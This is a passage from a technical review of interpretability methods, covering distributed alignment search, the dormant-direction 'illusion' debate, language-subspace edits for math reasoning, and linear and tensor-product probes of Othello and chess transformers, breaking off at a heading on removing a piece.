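- Swapping along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28) and a score of 0.08, which is true.

The network does store x₁ separately, but along a direction that uses both units.

### Distributed alignment search

In such a small network, the right direction can be read off the weights. For larger ones, Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains U so that swaps have the predicted effect. The researcher first writes a hypothesis about the network as a small program with named intermediate variables, and chooses a layer and a number of dimensions for each variable. Training then repeats these steps:

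1. Pick a base input and a source input.
2. Run the program on the base input, but with the variable set to its value for the source input. The result is the predicted output.
3. Make the corresponding swap in the network and measure how far its output is from the prediction.
4. Adjust U by gradient descent to reduce the difference, leaving the network's weights unchanged.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns how many dimensions to swap. During training, it can swap any fraction of each rotated coordinate.

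Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a three-layer network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The answer for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) is true, and for (A, B, C, C) it is false. They hypothesized that the network first computes whether the objects in each pair match. In the first layer, with 16 units, swaps along the learned directions reached 100% accuracy, while swaps of whole units reached at most 73%. In the third layer, DAS did no better than chance. An alternative hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object, never exceeded 55% accuracy. All these figures come from the pairs used to train U, so they may be somewhat too high.

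DAS can also find subspaces in networks that have learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance. It failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer had orders of magnitude more units than the 16 numbers in the input. They take the failures in small networks as evidence that DAS can't construct new behaviour from random structure. In wide networks, though, a high score is weak evidence of learned structure unless the same search scores much lower on an untrained network.

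A subspace can pass swap tests for a relation even if it stores only the items being related. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues used a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". In layer 9, DAS found a subspace for whether the first word implies the second, and swaps reached 100% accuracy. They then trained another rotation inside this subspace and found that it split into parts for the identities of the two words, with 97% to 98% accuracy. The subspace therefore contained the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. In the equality network, the same attempt to split the subspace scored about 50%, so that network had apparently computed the relation itself. By analogy, a chess subspace that passes every swap test for "the king is in check" might contain only the squares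 of the king and the attacking piece.

### Swaps that use a dormant direction

DAS searches for swaps that work, so it may find some that work for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap along a direction can change the output only if the two inputs have different scores along it and the later layers respond to changes along it. One direction can meet both conditions by combining two others that each meet only one.

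Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (a, b). The first is +1 or −1 depending on the concept, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every real input, and the network's output equals b. The concept therefore has no effect on the output. Take a base activation of (−1, 0), a source activation of (1, 0), and the unit vector v = (0.71, 0.71).

- The base has a score of −0.71 along v and the source has a score of 0.71, a difference of 1.41.
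- Adding 1.41 times v to the base activation gives (0, 1).
- The output changes from 0 to 1.

Swapping a alone, b alone or the whole activation leaves the output at 0. The swap along v works only because the difference in a pushes b to a value that no input produces. Makelov and colleagues call directions like that of a "causally disconnected" and directions like that of b "dormant", and they regard a subspace that depends on such a pair as an interpretability illusion.

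The same thing can happen in a network that does use the concept. Their toy example has three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and an output of 2h₂ + h₃, so it copies x. If x is 1 in the base input and 5 in the source, swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along (0.71, 0.71, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. The output is the same whether the swap acts through the third unit, which normally carries x, or through the second, which is normally dormant.

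Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small, the hidden layer of each MLP has 3,072 numbers, and a matrix W_out reduces them to the 768 of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer therefore have no effect on anything later. This suggests a test. Split the direction into

v = v_null + v_row

where W_out v_null = 0 and v_row is at right angles to all such ignored directions. If v represents the concept faithfully, a swap along v_row should work about as well as one along v. If v depends on a dormant direction, the effect should mostly disappear.

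Makelov and colleagues applied the test to sentences that name two people, repeat one of the names and break off just before the other. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John gives milk to somebody, GPT-2 Small correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to pick the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, and how often the model then preferred the wrong one. A reduction of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer preferred either name.

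| Part swapped | MLP: preference reduced by | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: preference reduced by | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| v_row only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| v_null only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, patching one direction had a large effect while patching the whole activation had a slightly negative one, as in the two-coordinate example. Removing v_null also eliminated most of the direction's effect. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. Each part of the residual stream affects at least one later layer, so for the v_null test Makelov and colleagues used the 192 dimensions read by three of the heads that pick the name.

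Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences. Using more dimensions didn't solve the problem, which was slightly stronger in 100-dimensional subspaces of the MLP. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

### The reply

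Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same results, with about 70% of answers flipped in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They disagree with Makelov et al. about what the results mean.

They object on technical grounds that the test also rejects directions everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, the third unit clearly carries the signal. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this vector in the swap formula changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The swap loses 80% of its effect, so the test would classify the third unit as an illusion.

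This calculation depends on the vector's length. Swapping along a line requires a unit vector, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the supposed illusion larger, but calculating the swap directly shows the opposite. But the rescaled test also passes the illusory direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). The network's output depends on only one direction, so the readable parts of the two vectors are identical once rescaled. The toy network is too small for the test to separate good directions from bad ones.

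The test is more useful in a wider layer. Let Δ = h₂ − h be the difference between the source and base activations. With unit vectors, a swap along v_row changes the MLP's output by this fraction of what the full swap achieves:

(Δ·v_row) / (|v_row|² (Δ·v))

If Δ points along v, the fraction is 1, even if most of v lies among the ignored directions. If the readable part of v doesn't vary between the two inputs, the fraction is 0. Wu and colleagues are right that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a faithful direction can therefore include some of them. The formula shows that including them doesn't by itself make a direction fail. Values between 0 and 1 are open to interpretation.

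Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network that computes x − x + x copies its input in more than one way, and that a swap that separates the terms reveals a real fact about the network. Makelov and colleagues had already considered the possibility that an MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the concept and normally cancel out. They found it implausible because nearly every MLP between two parts of a network that exchange information would need such a pair. Their result with random weights supports this objection, since training can't have put a representation of name order into a random matrix.

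Researchers also disagree about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues consider a flip rate of 4% a failure to find anything, and contrast it with rates of around 85% in their own work on a larger model, Alpaca. They add that the preference measure can mislead, because a fall in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference without changing the answer. But GPT-2's preference was much stronger than in their example, with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name. A reduction of 46.7% from that average leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1, so the swap changed the model's confidence considerably but seldom changed its answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is still a large effect for one component, because several components normally share such a signal.

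The two groups also disagree about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model give the source's answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts. This is a strong objection to the experiment on facts, but it doesn't apply to the one on names.

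Researchers still disagree about whether a route that is inactive on real inputs belongs in an account of how the network represents a concept. This matters little if the goal is only to control the output, but an inactive route leads to the wrong answer about where a network stores a chess position. The residual stream is a safer place to look because every layer's contribution at a token position passes through it, and researchers who edit the board states represented in Othello and chess models usually work there.

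### Removing language from mathematical reasoning

Estimating a subspace from labelled activations doesn't require searching for effects on the output. But editing that subspace can still improve a score for an unintended reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) examined a proposal that language models solve mathematics problems better after an edit that reduces the part of their middle-layer activations representing the problem's language. The study used the same problems in 11 languages and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

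They estimated the language subspace in two ways. One used the class means, with language as the label, which gives at most ten dimensions. The other subtracted the average activation over all translations of a problem, scaled what was left to equal length, and took its principal components. For comparison, they used the principal components of activations without any language labels, and a random subspace. The edit was a removal, not a swap:

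h' = h − λUUᵀh

A value of λ = 1 removes the subspace completely.

Punglia and colleagues first measured how much of the difference v between two translations lies inside each subspace, using |Uᵀv|²/|v|². On a set of grade-school problems, at the layer where the class-mean subspace captured least, ten dimensions from the class means captured between 24.0% and 44.8% of the difference, depending on the model. But the unlabelled components captured slightly more in two of the four models (26.5% against 24.0%, and 34.6% against 32.8%). The second labelled method captured more than the unlabelled components in all four.

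They then removed each ten-dimensional subspace and checked whether probes could still identify the language. One probe had been trained on the original activations and was left unchanged. Its accuracy at one middle layer of each model was:

| Model | Class means | Translation differences | Unlabelled components | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% |
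| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% |

Shuffled labels gave about 9%. In three of the models, removing the labelled subspaces hurt the probe more than removing a random subspace did, but in two of those three, removing the unlabelled components hurt it even more. The comparison with a random subspace is therefore not enough to show that the labelled subspaces are specific to language. A random subspace is a weak control because it contains hardly any of the variation between activations. New probes trained after the removal scored above 99.7% in every setting, so the edit disrupted one way of reading the language but left plenty of information about it elsewhere.

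Punglia and colleagues tried 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5-7B. Most versions reduced the language component in layers 10 to 19 and amplified it in layers 20 to 27. For each version, the researchers counted how often the answer was correct, how often it was in the language of the problem, and how often it was both.

| Edit | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
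| Class means, ten dimensions | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Class means, one dimension | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The ten-dimensional edit in the table had the highest accuracy of all 37, but about a fifth of its responses failed the language check. Twelve edits raised accuracy, but only three raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language. The best of these three raised that share by 1.6 percentage points. Punglia and colleagues chose and evaluated it on the same problems, so the gain needs confirmation on new ones. They also did not use the unlabelled or random subspaces when generating answers, so it is unclear whether the gain depends on language.

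Changing the prompt produced similar gains without editing the activations. When the worked examples and the answer cue were in Chinese but the problem was not, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 3.42 points across nine languages, while the share of responses in the right language fell by 95.45 points. With English examples, accuracy rose by 1.78 points and the share fell by 64.71 points. The edit may therefore improve accuracy by moving the model towards a language in which it solves the problems more accurately, rather than by removing interference with its reasoning.

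### Pins in a chess transformer

The comparison subspaces in the language study did not correspond to any concept. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* adds a control based on a related concept. In the 270-million-parameter transformer that reads a FEN string, a linear probe identified absolute pins much better than three baselines: a plain encoding of the board, an untrained model and random labels. Shifting activations along the difference between the class means also changed the model's evaluation of positions, often by enough to move it into a different bucket (range of values). By the usual standards, these results would be good evidence that the model represents pins and uses them.

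The next edit was the same size but along a placebo direction, for whether the king is in line with an opposing bishop, rook or queen. Every absolute pin requires this alignment, but the alignment often occurs without a pin. The placebo direction was nearly orthogonal to the pin direction, yet editing along it changed the evaluation more.

The comparison undermines the inference that, because editing the pin direction changes the evaluation, the model uses its knowledge of pins here. An edit along either direction might change the evaluation through some broader judgement about the king's safety. Random directions would be unlikely to reveal this, because few of them affect anything a chess player would recognise. The comparison doesn't prove that the model ignores pins, however. Alignment with the king matters in other ways, such as possible checks, so it is plausible that editing the alignment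 direction would have a strong effect anyway.

The model's recommended move also rarely changed, although its evaluation moved between buckets much more often. Both can happen because the choice of move depends on how the moves' values compare. Suppose three moves have values of 0.61, 0.55 and 0.40, and an edit lowers each by 0.05. All three evaluations change, but the first move is still the best. Measuring only the evaluation would therefore overstate the edit's effect on the model's play.

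In both this model and a version with 9 million parameters, the most effective edit was at a different layer from the most accurate probe. Choosing the layer by probe accuracy could therefore make an intervention look weaker than it would at another layer.

The blog post *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* describes a similar correction for another chess transformer, Maia-3. Earlier interventions had suggested that one attention head detects knight forks, where a knight attacks two pieces at once. Probes designed to separate forks from related cases showed that the head grades knight moves by how threatening they are and mostly suppresses quiet moves that achieve nothing.

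### Choosing a fair comparison

An edit along a concept's subspace should be compared with other edits of the same dimension and size. Lee and Vijayan (2026) made such a comparison in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*. They showed language models a few pairs, such as countries and capitals, and asked for the missing half of a new pair. They ranked 30 principal components of the residual stream by how well a linear formula could predict the answer's activation along each one from the activations of the question and the separator before the answer. They then edited the last separator's activation in five layers, along either the best three components or the worst three, with changes of equal length.

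In three of the four models, edits along the best three changed between 96% and 100% of answers, compared with 1% to 25% for the worst three. In the fourth, Gemma 3 27B, the difference depended on the task. The rates were 72% and 0% for countries and capitals, but only 9% and 6% for products and companies. Without the matched edits, a reader couldn't tell how much of the effect came from simply disturbing the activation.

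Matching the size of a control edit is harder for swaps because the two inputs determine how large the change is. A random 12-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional activation keeps about 15% of the length of the difference between two activations, so a swap there is a much smaller edit than one in a subspace chosen because the activations differ in it. Scaling the random swap up by a factor of six or seven makes the lengths equal but may produce activations the network never encounters. For a chess square, a better control is a swap in another square's subspace, with the same number of dimensions and a source game chosen to make the change similar in length. A swap for g5 should affect moves to and from g5 but leave the knight on f3 free to move elsewhere.

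Length alone doesn't show whether an edited activation is normal. In the two-coordinate example, (0, 1) is as long as the real activations (−1, 0) and (1, 0), but no input produces its second coordinate. A researcher can check for this by whitening the activations, as LEACE does, and comparing the length of h' − μ with the lengths for real activations. Whitening magnifies directions that normally vary little, so an edit that activates a dormant direction stands out. The check can miss impossible combinations of ordinary values, such as two white kings on the same board, so it is best to choose source games that make the edited board possible.

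Finally, the test should measure the network's behavior as well as its scores. For chess, this includes the change in each move's probability, whether the most probable move changes, and whether the moves the network now outputs are legal on the edited board. The legality check serves the same purpose as counting only correct answers in the right language. Removing the knight from f3 should stop moves by that knight, but if the swap also makes the network misplace a bishop, it has damaged the representation of the rest of the position.

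## Evidence from the structure of probe weights: Othello

Comparing the weights of many probes can show whether the subspaces for different squares have anything in common, which decoding, erasure and interventions on a single square can't. OthelloGPT is convenient for this because its probes are so accurate. With the labels "empty", "mine" and "yours", the ordinary probe for each of the 64 squares has three rows, so the board has 192 directions of 512 numbers each. After centring, the three directions for each square span two dimensions, so those for the whole board span at most 128.

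Those two dimensions seem to contain everything a linear probe can recover about a square. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a test that removed them from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. In BERT, by contrast, a new classifier could still read gender almost perfectly after the first probe's subspace was removed. The 33% is oddly low, since a probe that always chose the most common label for its square should do better on ordinary games, but it makes sense if the evaluation weighted the three labels equally.

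### Binding a colour to a square

Lee and colleagues asked whether the 192 directions could be built from a smaller set of vectors, one for each square and one for each label, combined by a fixed rule. They call the three labels "colours", although "mine" and "yours" describe ownership.

Their rule is the tensor product representation (TPR), which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way for neural networks to represent symbolic structures. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence "cats chase dogs" to explain the problem that the TPR solves. If a network stored a sentence by adding up one vector per word, it would store "dogs chase cats" as the same vector. Adding up square vectors and colour vectors would fail in the same way, because the sum would not show which colour belonged to which square.

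A TPR multiplies the two vectors before adding. The outer product rfᵀ of a square vector r and a colour vector f is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is rᵢfⱼ. The code for the whole board is the sum of these matrices,

B = Σₛ rₛ f_y(s)ᵀ

where y(s) is the colour on square s. Multiplying B by a square's vector, rₛᵀB, gives back the colour vector for that square, provided that the square vectors are at right angles and have length 1.

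A TPR probe looks for such a matrix inside an activation. It has three sets of weights, and training adjusts them all together:

- 64 square vectors, each with d_r numbers
- three colour vectors, each with d_f numbers
- a linear map M, which turns the activation h into a matrix B with d_r rows and d_f columns

The score for colour c on square s is

rₛᵀ B f_c

A softmax over the three colours then gives the probabilities, as in an ordinary probe. The score is still linear in h, so each pair of square and colour corresponds to one direction in activation space. Unlike an ordinary probe, however, this one must build all 192 directions from the same parts.

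### A board with two squares

Take a board with two squares, a and b. Let the square vectors be r_a = (1, 0) and r_b = (0, 1), and let the colour vectors be (−1, 0) for "empty", (1, 1) for "mine" and (1, −1) for "yours". If a holds one of my discs and b is empty, the outer products add up to a matrix B with the rows

(1, 1)

(−1, 0)

Multiplying by r_a picks out the first row. Its dot products with the colour vectors are 2 for "mine", 0 for "yours" and −1 for "empty". The second row gives 1 for "empty" and −1 for both "mine" and "yours", so the probe classifies both squares correctly.

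Suppose the activation has four numbers, and M copies the first two into the first row of B and the last two into the second row. The direction for "mine on a" is then (1, 1, 0, 0), and the direction for "mine on b" is (0, 0, 1, 1). An ordinary probe would have to learn these directions separately.

Now let the square vectors overlap by changing r_b to (0.6, 0.8). The outer products add up to a matrix with the rows (0.4, 1) and (−0.8, 0), and the scores change as follows:

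| Square | Square vectors | Empty | Mine | Yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (mine) | At right angles | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| b (empty) | At right angles | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| a (mine) | Overlapping | −0.4 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| b (empty) | Overlapping | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

The answers are still right, but the disc on a now affects the reading of b, where the margin has shrunk from 2 to 0.2.

M can correct for this, because the training doesn't force B to be the sum of outer products. If M produces the rows (1, 1) and (−2, −0.75) instead, the overlapping vectors give exactly the scores in the first two lines of the table. A complete correction exists whenever the square vectors are linearly independent. But 64 vectors of 52 numbers each can't be linearly independent, so there must be some interference between squares in a probe of that size. McCoy and colleagues note that reading a TPR can still be very accurate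 when its position vectors are not independent.

### Accuracy and edits to the board

Lee and colleagues trained TPR probes of many sizes on OthelloGPT's activations. At layer 7, a probe with 52 dimensions for the squares and two for the colours matched the roughly 99% accuracy of their ordinary probes, but one colour dimension was not enough.

A TPR probe of this size has (64 × 52) + (3 × 2) + (52 × 2 × 512) = 56,582 parameters, compared with 192 × 512 = 98,304 for the ordinary probes. This comparison overstates the reduction, because a third of the ordinary probes' parameters have no effect on the probabilities. The remaining 128 dimensions use 128 × 512 = 65,536 parameters, and the TPR probe has only 14% fewer than that.

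Cao and colleagues fitted a TPR probe of the same size at layer 5 and trained the ordinary probes on the same games with the same procedure. The compression lowered accuracy slightly, from 99.37% for the ordinary probes to 99.20% for the TPR probe, which raised the average number of wrong squares per board from 0.40 to 0.51. They also used the TPR probe to follow single captures. In each of 1,000 positions, they compared a move that turned over exactly one disc with another legal move that left that disc alone. The gap between the "mine" and "yours" scores for the disc differed by 14 points between the two moves, so the probe responds strongly to a single capture.

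To test whether OthelloGPT's output depends on what the probe reads, Lee and colleagues edited the board in 1,000 held-out positions. They chose an occupied square at random and either changed the disc's owner or emptied the square. They kept only edits that gave a legal board with a different set of legal moves. With ordinary probes, the edit added the direction for the new colour to the activation, much as Nanda and colleagues had done. With the TPR probe, they first worked out the change in B,

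ΔB = rₛ(f_new − f_old)ᵀ

and then used the pseudoinverse of M to find the smallest change in the activation that would produce it. They made the edit at every layer, at the latest move. A move counted as predicted if the network gave it a probability above 1%, and every missing or extra move counted as an error.

Both methods left almost no errors, even when several squares changed at once. The directions in both probes therefore influence the network's choice of moves. But since the ordinary directions work just as well, the edits give no reason to prefer the TPR description. Lee and colleagues also tried every combination of ten strengths per edit in each position, so the near-zero error probably reflects the best combination for each position rather than one fixed setting.

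### What the factorisation demands

A TPR probe with 64 square dimensions imposes no structure on the probe weights. M can give each square two rows of its own, so any set of 64 three-way probes can be written in this form, even if their classification tasks are unrelated. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this. They computed the direction that a TPR probe implies for each square and colour, and compared it with the corresponding direction from the ordinary probes after centring both. As expected, the match was nearly perfect with 64 dimensions.

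The same applies to their second design, which gives each row and each column of the board its own vector. It uses eight dimensions for the rows, eight for the columns and two for the colours. That is again enough to treat every square separately, and the learned row vectors were nearly at right angles to each other. The success of this version doesn't show whether OthelloGPT represents d3 as "column d, row 3".

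The form becomes a real constraint below 64 dimensions, because some square vectors must then be linear combinations of others. For example, if the vector for d3 were the average of the vectors for c3 and e3, the direction for "mine on d3" would have to be the average of the directions for "mine on c3" and "mine on e3". The same would hold for "yours" and "empty". The directions in an ordinary probe don't have to be related in this way.

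However, the constraint is mild at the sizes Lee and colleagues used. With 56 square dimensions, the implied directions still had high cosine similarity to the ordinary ones. They interpret this as a sign that the ordinary directions may be projections of something more structured, but we would expect high similarity with or without shared structure. Even if the ordinary directions for different squares were all at right angles, a 56-dimensional bottleneck that treats every square alike could reproduce each of them with a cosine of √(56/64) ≈ 0.94.

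One of their controls also shows that a TPR probe can be accurate on a code that has no shared square vectors or colour vectors. They gave each of the 192 pairs of square and colour its own random vector and encoded each real Othello position as the sum of the 64 vectors that applied. A TPR probe trained on this code also reached 99% accuracy.

### Is it more than low rank?

Every direction in the TPR probe is a combination of the 52 × 2 = 104 rows of M, so the probe has rank at most 104. Lee and colleagues therefore checked whether any low-rank version of the ordinary probes would do as well. They took the 192 × 512 matrix W of ordinary directions and kept only its k largest singular values. A rank-k matrix takes k × (192 + 512) parameters, so rank 80 matches the TPR probe's parameter count. Accuracy was 85% at rank 80, and reaching 99% took rank 120, with about 50% more parameters than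 the TPR probe. Lee and colleagues conclude that the TPR probe has learned something beyond a low-rank decomposition.

This comparison holds the number of parameters equal, but it sets a probe of rank 80 against one of up to 104. A rough calculation shows how much the rank alone might matter. Suppose that the three colours are equally common, that different squares are independent, and that the colour vectors have length 1 and meet at 120°. Now compress the board's 128 dimensions to k in a way that treats all squares alike, and let p = k/128. Each square keeps a fraction p of its own signal. Interference from the other squares has a standard deviation of

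√(p(1 − p)/2)

along each axis, and the nearest wrong answer begins at a distance of p × sin 60°. If the interference is roughly normal, the accuracies are:

| Rank | Estimate from rank alone | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90% | 85% (truncated ordinary probes) |
| 104 | 99% | about 99% (TPR probe) |
| 120 | over 99.9% | 99% (truncated ordinary probes) |

Othello positions violate these assumptions, so the close agreement is partly luck. The ordinary probes are also only about 99% accurate, which limits the last row. Still, the estimate shows that a difference in rank is enough to explain most of the gap between 85% and 99%, without any special structure.

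Truncation is also a weak baseline. By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the k largest singular values gives the rank-k matrix closest to the original weights (*Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, 2026), but not necessarily the most accurate rank-k probe. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) warns that truncation can discard small weights that matter because they act on very active inputs.

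A better truncation would minimise the error in the scores instead of the error in the weights. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, this means truncating WΣ^(1/2) and then multiplying the result by Σ^(−1/2). Centring W first matters here too, but Lee and colleagues mention centring only for the cosine comparison.

The strongest comparison would be with an ordinary probe trained under a rank limit from the start. Its weights would be a product of two matrices,

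W = AC

with k columns in A and k rows in C. Probes of this kind are easy to train. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), for instance, a similar construction limits the rank of a probe for whether two parts of an image belong to the same object. Lee and colleagues report no such probe for Othello, either in the main text or in the appendices, which cover accuracy by layer, the full-size case and training settings.

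A trained probe of rank 104 could always match the TPR probe on the training data, because every TPR probe of this size is itself a probe of rank 104 or less. We don't know how much lower the rank could be while still matching it. If a trained probe reached 99% accuracy at rank 80, it would equal the TPR probe in both accuracy and number of parameters without having squares and colours built into its structure. The claim of additional structure would then lose its main numerical support.

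If a probe with only a rank limit needed a rank close to 104 to match the TPR probe, it would have about 73,216 parameters, and the TPR probe would have 23% fewer. The entire saving would come from the matrix A, where 3,334 numbers for squares and colours would replace 19,968 free weights. That would be evidence of a regular pattern, especially if the TPR probe did worse when "mine" and "yours" were swapped on a random half of the squares. The swap only reorders the rows of W, so it can't affect the rank-limited probe.

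A result from language models shows that compressibility can have another explanation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) studied linear maps that extract facts about a subject, with a separate map for each relation. They compressed collections of these maps into small tensor networks without losing much accuracy. They also applied each map to subjects from other relations and concluded that the maps extract recurring, coarse properties rather than distinct relations. Probes can therefore share structure because their labels overlap in meaning or tend to occur together.

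### The geometry of the square vectors

The arrangement of the 64 square vectors is better evidence of something specific to OthelloGPT. The probe receives no information about which squares are adjacent. Yet when Lee and colleagues reduced the 52-dimensional vectors to three dimensions for a plot, the vectors formed a saddle-shaped surface on which the board's rows and columns were visible.

They checked this impression against two baselines. The first was the random code already described, which keeps real Othello positions but replaces OthelloGPT's activations. The second used boards with each square coloured independently at random, to show whether the form of the probe alone produces a board-like arrangement.

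One test took the vectors nearest to each square's vector, using as many as the square has neighbours on the board (three for a corner, five for an edge and eight elsewhere). For OthelloGPT, about 60% of these vectors belonged to adjacent squares, compared with about 11% if squares were chosen at random. Most of the rest belonged to squares on the same row, column or diagonal. Both baselines returned many more unrelated squares.

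Another test grouped all 2,016 pairs of squares by how many rows and columns apart the squares are, and predicted each pair's cosine similarity from its group's average. R² is the share of the variation in cosine similarity that these predictions explain.

| Probe trained on | R² |
|---|---|
| OthelloGPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Random code, real positions | 0.24 |
| Random colours | 0.03 |

Fitting 63 group averages to 2,016 unrelated numbers would explain about 3% of the variation by chance, so the figure for random colours is not evidence of any geometry.

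The bottleneck plausibly explains the 0.24. With too few dimensions, some squares have to interfere with each other, and interference does the least harm between squares that tend to have the same colour. Discs in Othello change owner in lines, so nearby squares are often alike, and a probe can learn this from the positions alone. The increase from 0.24 to 0.54 has to come from OthelloGPT's activations. The network may store related squares in related ways, or it may compute their contents with the same components, so that its errors and certainty are similar for adjacent squares. Neither baseline uses the activations of an untrained network, so they don't show how much of the increase depends on training.

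Another problem with reading geometry from these weights is that different square vectors can produce identical scores. In the two-square example, the cosine between r_a and r_b could be 0 or 0.6 with the same scores. In general, multiplying all the square vectors by any invertible matrix leaves the scores unchanged if M is adjusted to compensate. Lee and colleagues note that the factorisation is not unique.

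M and the softmax can compensate for any change from one triangle of colour vectors to another, so the triangle's shape carries no information about the network's scores. Lee and colleagues found that one main axis of the triangle separated empty from occupied squares and the other separated "mine" from "yours", but a different triangle could have given the same scores. When Cao and colleagues repeated their fit with different random seeds, an angle between the colour vectors moved from 131.3° to 104.5° with no change in accuracy. They therefore plot differences between scores and ignore the coordinates of the colour vectors.

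The square vectors are less arbitrary, because weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, favours some solutions over others. Lee and colleagues trained the baselines in the same way, so the contrast between 0.54 and 0.24 is still meaningful. They give only one value for each condition, though, and the spread between seeds could be considerable. A more reliable measure would use the matrix

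R(RᵀR)⁻¹Rᵀ

where the rows of R are the square vectors. Its entries describe which squares share dimensions, and they stay the same under every change that M can undo. With 64 independent square vectors it is the identity matrix, which confirms that the geometry concerns how the probe shares out too few dimensions.

### From reading to storage

Lee and colleagues claim only that the directions of the ordinary probes can be factorised in this way. They don't claim that OthelloGPT computes with tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and colours, and they leave the network's mechanism to future work. They also point out that a researcher has to know which structure to look for. Shared colour vectors are hard to detect in Othello because three labels need only two dimensions per square. Chess has 13 labels, so there is more for its squares to share.

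The TPR probe tests how a board can be read from an activation, but directions for reading can differ greatly from the directions in which the network writes. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) tests the writing directions by fitting a TPR that predicts the whole activation from a description of the input, then giving the predicted activation to the rest of the network. In six small recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers, the predictions explained 94% of the variation in the activations on average, and the networks still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. Zhang and McCoy also used a formula to derive linear probes from the fitted TPRs, without training on labels. These probes largely matched trained ones and had low accuracy at the same list positions.

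McCoy and colleagues add a test that a list of separate directions can't pass. They fitted TPRs to sentences in which a word such as "scientist" never appeared as the subject, and the TPRs still predicted the activations for sentences where it did. An equivalent test for Othello would fit a TPR only to activations from positions where the mover has no disc on b6, then use it to construct an activation for a position where the mover does. If OthelloGPT then predicted the right legal moves, shared square and colour vectors would be a much better explanation than 192 separate directions.

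## Evidence from chess models trained on move sequences

The main experiments on chess models trained on move sequences test whether the network tracks the board and whether it uses that information to choose moves. They rely on probes and edits that use one direction for each piece on each square. They do not address the further question of whether the directions for different squares share parts.

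In January 2024, Karvonen (2024) reported in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* that a network with 50 million parameters played at about 1300 Elo, roughly the level of a casual club player, after one day of training on five million games. In the paper that followed, the 8-layer and 16-layer models made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. Their win rates against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish were 46% and 64%, counting a draw as half a win.

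### Reading all 64 squares

In the 8-layer model, Karvonen's probes worked best at layer 6, where they identified the contents of 99.1% of squares. In the 16-layer model, they reached 99.6%, but did not match the smaller model's best accuracy until layer 12. The deeper network took twice as many layers to compute the board to the same accuracy, even though computing it earlier would have left more layers for choosing a move.

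An accuracy of 99.6% still means about one wrong square in every four boards. Probes of networks with random weights got about 75% of squares right, probably because many squares are empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for most of the game. Scores for individual pieces show the effect of training more clearly. The F1 score combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases the probe finds). In the trained networks, all 13 labels had an F1 score of at least 0.97. In the random networks, the scores for pieces ranged from 0.47 to 0.68.

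### Removing a piece

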